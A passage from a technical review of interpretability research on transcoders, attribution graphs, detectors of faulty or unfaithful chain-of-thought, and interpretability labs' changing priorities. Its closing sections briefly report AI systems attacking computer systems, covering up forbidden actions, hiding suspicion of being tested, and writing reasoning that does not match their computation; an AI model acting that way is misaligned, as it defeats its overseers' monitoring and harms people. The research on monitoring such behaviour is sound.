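$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Neurons $e$ and $f$ detect the two ways in which $a$ and $b$ can differ, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The sum of all four reaches 2 only if both XORs are true:

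| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | Sum | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs perfectly. In the per-layer transcoder (PLT), the second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had 32 features available in each layer but used eight in the first and none in the second. Four of the eight each respond to one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write both the first-layer values and $i$. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false, and cancel intermediate values that shouldn't be there.

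A graph made from this CLT would show $i$ coming directly from the inputs, and $e$ through $h$ would have no outgoing edges. The graph would contain no errors, so its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. But if we set $e$ through $h$ to zero before the second layer of the real network reads them, that layer's neuron receives −1 and stays off. The CLT would still write the same $i$.

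### Why training favours the shortcut

The cause is the sparsity penalty in the CLT's training loss, which depends on the length of all of a feature's output directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, that length only doubles, and a tanh function then removes most of the difference. In an invented example, a feature writing to one layer adds $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96, to the penalty, while a feature writing to four layers adds $\tanh(4)$, or 0.999. Four separate features, one in each layer, would add 3.86. TopK limits only the number of active features, so the extra output directions add no penalty.

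A shortcut can require more features, because a network with fewer layers usually needs more units to compute the same thing. The toy CLT, for example, needed eight features to replace five neurons. However, the penalty counts only features that are active on a given input, so a large CLT can keep a big table of special cases with little added penalty.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the length for each layer separately, so that writing to four layers would incur about the same penalty as using four features. In an informal trial on CLTs for Qwen3, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. But a CLT could still skip steps within those five layers,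 and the researchers had not tested either idea themselves.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Ameisen and colleagues had already found an example of this in their own graphs. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a model should continue with Denmark. The PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next, and the CLT replaces them all with features in layer 1. This simplification is helpful here because the repeated features represent the same concept and not separate steps of reasoning. It also helps explain why the average path length is 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

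But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If the model works this way, the CLT has removed an interaction between two concepts along with the repetition.

To look for the bias more generally, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and matching PLTs on GPT-2 small. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number in the PLTs hardly varied between layers. On dozens of prompts for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers. In the PLT graphs, contributions built up steadily through the model.

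Both results fit the theory, but neither measures how many steps are missing. A CLT attributes all of a feature's output to the layer where the feature begins. A concept that the model simply keeps active from layer 0 to layer 10 therefore looks the same as a shortcut past layers 1 to 9.

Features don't always pile up in the first layer, either. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, let all 36 layers of a CLT for Qwen3-8B compete for 360 active features per token. The third layer received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would seem to justify, and the last received only 0.9. Their explanation is similar to that of Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to later layers with little added penalty. But layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and it is in the part of the model that is hardest to reconstruct. An uneven count justifies little more than a closer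 look at the graph.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In every layer they examined, features that wrote mostly to later layers were less likely to match a real neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a hint that the connections across layers are not faithful to the model. Another explanation is that a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers need not match any single neuron.

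### Two accounts of a software license

The choice of transcoder can change the conclusion a researcher draws. The MIT license, a software license that appears widely online, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "or" with almost complete confidence. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model had memorized the passage or was also using general knowledge of grammar.

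In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce the answer. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another such verb. Some paths also run directly from words typical of the license to the "sell" features. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar, and memorization adjusts the output.

The CLT graph has a "sell" group too, and a feature for the commas in this particular list, but no counterpart to the present-tense group. Most of its paths lead straight back to features in layers 0 and 1 for individual words, or to features that are active almost everywhere. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the whole passage.

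The researchers then tested the present-tense features on other text. These features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists, and in none of 20 prompts without them. Multiplying them by −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT License. It also changed the predictions in a license the researchers made up, to words like "publishing" and "printing", so the features can't just be part of a memory of the MIT License.

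The case for the PLT account is incomplete. Reversing a feature doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on it. The two transcoders also came from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed to their different results. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT account could be correct for this prompt and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the PLT.

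#### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

One objection to the license case is that the CLT merely missed a feature in the middle layers, as any transcoder sometimes will. The researchers accept that it missed one, but reply that the penalty makes the CLT tend to miss features in those layers in particular. Their reply holds only if the same pattern appears on many prompts, and they present only this one in detail.

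Another objection is that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unusual inputs. The CLT matches the toy network on the 16 training inputs, but it must fail on some others. When $c$ and $d$ are equal, $i$ turns on once $a$ and $b$ differ by more than 2. When $c$ is 1 and $d$ is −1, $i$ turns on once $a$ and $b$ differ by more than 1. The boundary between "on" and "off" therefore bends. Each first-layer feature switches on along a straight boundary, and no finite number of them can reproduce the bend exactly.

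Lange and colleagues also think that faithfulness means more than good prediction. One program could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both would give the right answer on every input, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. This difference may not matter to someone who wants to predict failures, but it is essential to someone who wants to know whether the model used Texas as a step in reaching the answer "Austin".

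### Per-layer transcoders can mislead too

A PLT can't skip a layer, because it has to compute each MLP's output from that MLP's own input. This limits how far it can depart from the model, but it can still replace what happens inside one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

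On random lists, a transcoder learns these two features for each number, which is correct. Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that responds specifically to $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The original layer treats every number separately and has no special response to $p$. But the transcoder can handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The ordinary features for those three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. More repetition and a stronger penalty both made a single feature for $p$ more likely.

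To see what goes wrong, take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose the other features stay off. At $p$, the new feature has an activity of $3 - 2 = 1$, so the output is exactly right. If the first number falls to 0.9, the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three numbers, and the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The matrices of slopes at $p$ show the difference:

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

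These matrices are Jacobians, which Shabalin and Piotrowski also used to compare transcoders with neurons. By their measure, the two matrices have a similarity of only 0.58, even though the outputs at $p$ are identical. In a language model, a common phrase or a popular license could have the same role as $p$, and a graph would then show memorization that happens only in the transcoder.

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

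$$\left\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\right\|_F^2.$$

Computing both matrices in full would take too long for a large model, but one can estimate the difference between them by comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy example, this removed the feature for $p$, although some ordinary features remained slightly inaccurate.

The remedy could fail if a transcoder learned features with very large weights that are barely active, which would improve its slopes without improving its mechanism. An exact match may also be undesirable if the model uses superposition. Changing a concept spread over ten neurons disturbs whatever else those neurons represent, and a readable transcoder should probably leave those disturbances out. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and it tests the remedy only on the toy layer.

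### A helix or a lookup table

A transcoder's account can also be correct but make the model's method hard to recognize. The usual example is addition. The graph for 36 + 59 contains features for particular combinations, such as "6 + 9". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers and arrived at a very different description.

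They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B place the numbers from 0 to 99 on something like a helix. A model's state for the number $a$ is roughly a fixed matrix times the list

$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\Big],$$

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period works like a clock face. With a period of 10, the number 36 sits at 216° and 59 sits at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where every number ending in 5 sits. The other periods supply further information, such as whether the sum is odd and roughly how large it is.

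They tested this by taking a prompt with a different first number and inserting only the correct number's helix position. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the complete state raised it by 8.34, and inserting an ordinary statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore describes numbers very well for addition, but it did worse than the summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so these models must also represent something else about numbers.

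The helix and the lookup features are probably two descriptions of much the same mechanism. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features tend to cover a smooth curve in patches, with each feature responding to one stretch and only the whole group showing the curve's shape. A "6 + 9" feature could likewise be a patch of a smooth rule for adding last digits. Ameisen and colleagues also see a similarity, since their graphs combine rough and precise information about the sum much as the clocks do. But some of their important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit any clock. The two studies also used different models, so nobody has yet shown that the accounts describe the same computation.

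Work on single neurons helps connect them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they fall into groups, each computing the sum for one period. A graph of these neurons would show individual units, as a transcoder graph does, but grouping them by period reveals the clocks.

In the same note as the absolute-value example, Olah treats approximating a smooth structure with many discrete features as a problem of simplicity, which makes a model harder to understand but doesn't make the account false. I think that is right for a single sum, but it is less reassuring if someone takes "lookup table" to mean "memorized answers", because we would expect a table of unrelated entries to handle new cases differently from a general rule.

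#### A shape the model doesn't compute with

The geometry of a model's representations can also be misleading. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary addition neurons, then converting 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, although it represents the months as one. They located the part of the model's state that holds the sum and copied it from month questions into addition problems. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month.

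Llama also computed the correct sum for many of the questions it got wrong. For example, it might fail to say what comes twenty months after October but still have computed 30. The researchers found this intermediate step without a transcoder, and neither the circle nor the answer would have revealed it.

### What a missing step is worth

A CLT tends to remove intermediate steps, so the lack of a "Texas" feature in its graph is weak evidence that the model went straight from Dallas to Austin. Conclusions that a model "just memorized" something need particular care, because a collapsed circuit looks the same as memorization. A step that appears despite this tendency is slightly more credible, but confirming that the model uses it still requires an intervention. PLT graphs can err in the other direction, because their long chains can make the strengthening of a single concept look like several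 steps.

A sensible check is to trace the same prompt and the same output with a CLT, with PLTs and with the model's own neurons. For open models that have both kinds of transcoder, circuit-tracer can make the first two graphs, and RelP can supply the neuron graph. Before comparing, one should merge features that repeat a concept over neighbouring layers and look at how much of each graph consists of errors. For the Dallas prompt, the results might look like this:

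| What the graphs show | Likely explanation | Test in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs and neurons show Texas, and the CLT doesn't | The CLT merged two steps | Replace the Texas activity with California activity and look for "Sacramento" |
| PLTs show a chain of Dallas features, and the CLT shows one | The model strengthens one concept over several layers | Check whether later layers write in a new direction |
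| Only one transcoder shows Texas | Another method missed it, or the transcoder invented it | Suppress it, and see whether it returns after retraining |
| No graph shows Texas | There is no such step, or errors or attention hide it | Copy the state at "Dallas" from a prompt about Oakland |

The last test can show that information about the city matters, but not that the model first identified the state. In the second row, output in a new direction suggests a real step, because a layer that only strengthens "Dallas" should write more in the same direction. Lange and colleagues propose a further test that stops a later layer from reading what an earlier one wrote and leaves everything else in place. If the later layer still makes its contribution, the two were working in parallel. If the contribution disappears, the later layer needed the earlier one. The contribution would also disappear in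 a chain of Copenhagen features that activate one another, so the direction of the output matters here too.

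## Practical uses: detecting faulty reasoning and investigating unwanted behaviour

An attribution graph could be useful even if nobody knows whether it shows how the model reached its answer. If graphs of wrong reasoning steps tend to look different from graphs of right ones, a classifier can learn the difference without anyone labelling the nodes. Four papers released between October 2025 and May 2026 try this. They are a good test of whether tracing is worth the effort, because other ways of guessing that a model has made a mistake, such as checking how confident it is in its next word, take much less computation.

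### Classifiers that read the shape of a graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write out its reasoning on arithmetic expressions, true-or-false (Boolean) expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A program marked each step of the arithmetic and Boolean problems as right or wrong. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model marked the steps, and people checked a substantial part of its marking.

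In circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), the researchers replaced the model's MLPs with per-layer transcoders, made an attribution graph for each reasoning step and summarised it as a list of numbers. Some of these describe the graph as a whole, such as how many features survive pruning and how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others describe how active and influential the features are, and in which layers. The rest describe the connections, such as density, the share of possible edges that exist. The researchers then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

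The main score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%. On arithmetic, CRV reached 92.5%, while the best simpler method, a confidence score computed from the logits, reached 76.5%.

That is a big gap, but even at 92.5%, CRV would raise many false alarms in practice. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps also flags 37% of the right ones, compared with 63% for the best simpler method. If one step in a hundred were wrong, only about one in 40 of CRV's flags would point to a real error. Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes too much computation to be a practical checker, and present it as a scientific instrument.

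In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied much the same method to code written by Gemma 2 2B, with one graph per line. They used short Python problems from the MBPP dataset and also translated them into Java and C++. They added a statistic that compares the influence of error nodes with that of features, because they expected computations the transcoder can't explain to go wrong more often. GPT-4o labelled which lines were faulty, so the classifier learned to predict those labels rather than whether the program passes its tests.

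The table gives the AUROC for both studies. The last column shows the best result for a classifier trained on one other dataset from the same study.

| Test data | Trained on the same kind of data | Best simpler method | Trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 69.6% (Boolean) |
| Boolean | 75.9% | 58.8% | 61.6% (arithmetic) |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 57.0% (arithmetic) |
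| Python | 79.9% | 51.4% | 55.4% (Java) |
| Java | 68.1% | 57.5% | 62.2% (Python) |
| C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% | 59.3% (Java) |

The comparison with simpler methods is somewhat tilted towards the graphs, because the graph classifiers learned from labelled examples of the same task, while most of the simpler methods involve no training. Zhao and colleagues included two trained probes, which read the model's average internal state over a step, but these scored only 53% to 56%. The code study had no trained baseline. CRV's list of numbers also includes the probability and uncertainty of the next token, so it contains some of the information the simpler methods use.

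CRV depends least on the graph's shape, meaning how its nodes are connected. Leaving out the statistics about connections lowered its arithmetic score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out those about activity and influence lowered it to 88.3%. Since only the influence scores require a graph, an obvious next experiment would be to train the same classifier on activities alone, which would avoid the tracing.

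Both groups also corrected individual mistakes by changing a feature. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. When the researchers set a very active multiplication feature in the last layer to zero, the model added first and got 147. In the code study, switching off one feature fixed a binary search that could have run forever. These single cases provide little evidence about the classifiers. Removing a last-layer feature that promotes multiplication should make multiplication less likely, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Someone also had to read the node's label to find the feature, which is the step these classifiers were supposed to avoid.

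#### Answers based on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents and the model answers from them. The model can answer incorrectly even when it has been given the right passage. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied this failure in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the answers.

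The study added up the links between features to get links between tokens, then calculated six statistics: the longest path, the average number of edges per node, the density, two counts of three-node patterns, and how far influence concentrates in one node. Graphs for right answers had longer paths, more connections and less concentration. A neural network that took the graphs and these statistics as input was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the language model whether its own answer was right, which was the only baseline. This may not mean 11.53 percentage points, because the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement.

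In the graphs for wrong answers, the question had less influence on its own later processing and more on the parts of the answer taken from the documents. Guo and colleagues therefore strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents in early layers, then strengthened the link between question and answer in later layers. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points, or 34 questions, on a set of 667 questions with both helpful and distracting passages. They compared this only with the unchanged model. Repeating the question after the documents might have the same effect without requiring access to the model's internals.

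### Faulty reasoning, or just a hard question?

A classifier can score well without detecting anything about reasoning, because models make more mistakes on hard problems and the classifier may only be recognizing those problems. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by testing arithmetic expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, and CRV still performed best each time. This rules out the number of operators as the explanation for CRV's results. But steps within one expression also differ in difficulty. Multiplying 7 by 98 is harder than adding 5 and 9, and CRV may have learned to flag large multiplications.

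Length is a similar problem. In both the reasoning and the code study, one of the more informative statistics is the total number of active features, which grows with the amount of text. A longer text also leaves room for longer paths, which are one of the signs of a right answer in the retrieval study. Guo and colleagues balanced the number of right and wrong answers but not their lengths. I would first want to know how well a classifier would do if it knew only the length of the step, its position and the operation involved, but none of the three studies reports this.

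The last column of the table is the best evidence on whether CRV detects a general sign of faulty reasoning, and the results are mostly negative. Such a sign should carry over from one task to another. But CRV does worse on GSM8K than the simple confidence score when trained on arithmetic, and it scores 44%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on Boolean problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different traces in different tasks. That may be true, but we would see the same results if the classifier had instead learned what a hard step looks like in each dataset.

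A classifier trained on all three datasets scores 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on GSM8K, about as good as the specialized versions, but the Boolean score drops from 75.9% to 65.2%. These results also don't establish whether one rule works across tasks, since a classifier could first recognize the task and then apply the rule for that task.

He and colleagues are more optimistic and describe the signs of faulty code as universal across programming languages. But they compared the transferred classifiers with the model's confidence in its top token, not with the best simpler method for each language. On C++, the classifier trained on Java beats that method by 0.2 or 0.3 points, and the one trained on Python does worse.

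A fairer test would compare the model's right and wrong answers to closely matched questions, such as the same word problem with slightly different numbers. The questions would then hardly differ in topic or length, and would differ much less in difficulty.

### Written reasoning that doesn't match the computation

A model can also write reasoning that is correct but isn't how it got the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backwards from a user's hint. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tracing every token of a long answer takes too much computation, so they trace a few in each sentence, preferring those where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. A neural network turns each sentence's attribution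 graph into a short vector. Their method, CIE-Scorer, then measures how much these vectors, and the relations between them, differ from a second set made from the model's internal state at layer 15.

Accuracy on the four datasets was as follows:

| Subject of the questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Best method without tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | Out of memory | 57.5% (add mistakes to the reasoning and see if the answer changes) |
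| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% | 67.8% (reword the reasoning and see if the answer changes) |
| Maths | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% (ask a language model to judge) |
| Biology | 78.0% | Out of memory | 70.2% (ask a language model to judge) |

CIE-Scorer scores highest in every test, by 3.3 to 11.5 points. In maths, CRV scores more than ten points below a language model that simply reads the text.

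CIE-Scorer may not detect actual unfaithfulness, because people labelled the examples without being able to see the model's computation. They looked for signs such as a justification that seems to come after the fact, so a detector that agrees with them has learned what looks unfaithful to a reader. A reader could easily have missed, for example, that Haiku was working backwards.

The method compares two sets of internal states, although its name also suggests a comparison between what the model computes and what it writes. The written reasoning is itself represented by internal vectors, taken from layer 15. Training adjusts both sets of vectors so that the distance between them is small for examples labelled faithful and large for the others. The method is in effect another trained classifier, and the distance does not independently measure a mismatch.

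Detectors seem to transfer between subjects better here than with CRV, except to or from maths. A detector trained on biology did as well on logic as one trained on logic, measured by F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful examples a detector finds with how often its flags are right. But a detector can get a moderate F1 score by flagging every example. If a third of the examples were unfaithful, this would give 50%, and Shen and colleagues report only 60.8% for the detector trained and tested on logic.

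### What reasoning training changes in a model

Tracing has produced more specific results where researchers interpret the features and use them to compare two models. A reasoning model is a language model with further training to write long chains of thought before it answers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, wanted to know what this training changes. They left the original model's MLPs in place and trained a transcoder $T$ to supply only the difference:

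$$\hat{h}_\ell = \hat{h}'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}_{\mathrm{base}}(\hat{h}'_\ell) + T^{\ell}(\hat{h}'_\ell).$$

Here $\hat{h}'_\ell$ is the residual stream after the reasoning model's own attention at layer $\ell$. Every feature in $T$ therefore describes something that the training changed in an MLP. $T$ is called a transcoder adapter.

The difference was much simpler than a whole MLP. The adapters needed between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with the 20 to 200 that ordinary transcoders typically need. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the original MLPs back without an adapter changed the top token 28.5% of the time. With the largest adapter, this fell to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% the researchers got by retraining the MLPs directly.

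A language model sorted the features of one adapter by what activates them. Only about 9% related to the habits of reasoning models, such as revisiting an assumption. Around 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% responded to maths, science or code. Removing the reasoning features shortened the answers, which averaged 7,200 tokens, by about 4,400 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Removing the language features lowered accuracy by almost as much, 2.7 points, but shortened the answers by only half as much. Much of the improvement from training therefore seems to have little to do with the visible style of reasoning.

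These models often write "Wait" before rechecking their work. In one competition problem, the model had correctly reached 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this to adapter features that promote hesitation words and others active on the formatting at the start of the prompt. They found no significant link from the "70", and no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing doubt. The training seems to have added a reflex to hesitate, though the original model's MLPs might still do some checking that the graph wouldn't show.

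They then collected all the features of these two kinds, 5,623 in total, or about 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, which was almost certain to happen because most of the features were chosen for promoting such words. Less predictably, answers became about half as long with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. On the hardest, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Adding both kinds of feature to a model without the adapter brought the hesitation back, while adding either kind alone did little. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

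Suppressing the features in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, but accuracy fell further. If the only goal is shorter answers, forbidding the word "wait" is a better first option. The trace is more useful for explaining the behaviour, but it explains only part of it because the adapter doesn't cover what training changed in attention.

### Two laboratories change priorities

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now try to solve safety problems directly, choose problems where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress on test tasks that stand in for the real goal. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, explains the change by saying that Nanda sees no path to a deep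 and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, and considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, simple probes and reading the chain of thought, and trying something more complex only when those fail. Most of the graph classifiers above would probably not meet this standard, because the studies didn't try very hard to get good results from the simple methods.

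Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, reported a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding models' mechanisms by breaking them into components. It now prioritizes work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalize.

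Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. There is also more unwanted behaviour to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

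Tracing is still useful to Anthropic for investigating unwanted behaviour. The team's study of why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to users with harmful aims needed feature interactions to explain the result. But monitoring has to be fast, and it is easier to read off which concepts are present than to trace where they came from. The Jacobian lens does this, as do natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal state into a readable description. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used these autoencoders and found that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

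#### The case for full circuit analysis

Many researchers still want to understand the whole mechanism. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked on this full time in 2025, while Shallow Review (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. Both estimates are rough, and at least one researcher is on both lists.

Their best argument, made in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that the pragmatic standard selects for work that beats a baseline, even if it explains nothing. Interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with methods that don't look inside the model. CRV is a fair example, since it beat its baselines on three tasks but what it had detected remained unclear. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories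 in advance. That is true, but it would justify almost any basic research and isn't a reason to study circuits in particular.

Goodfire's neuron-based programme is a more specific response to the pessimism. If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers can trace the model's own parts and avoid the problems transcoders cause. Even then, the number of neurons a large model uses at once would remain a problem. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
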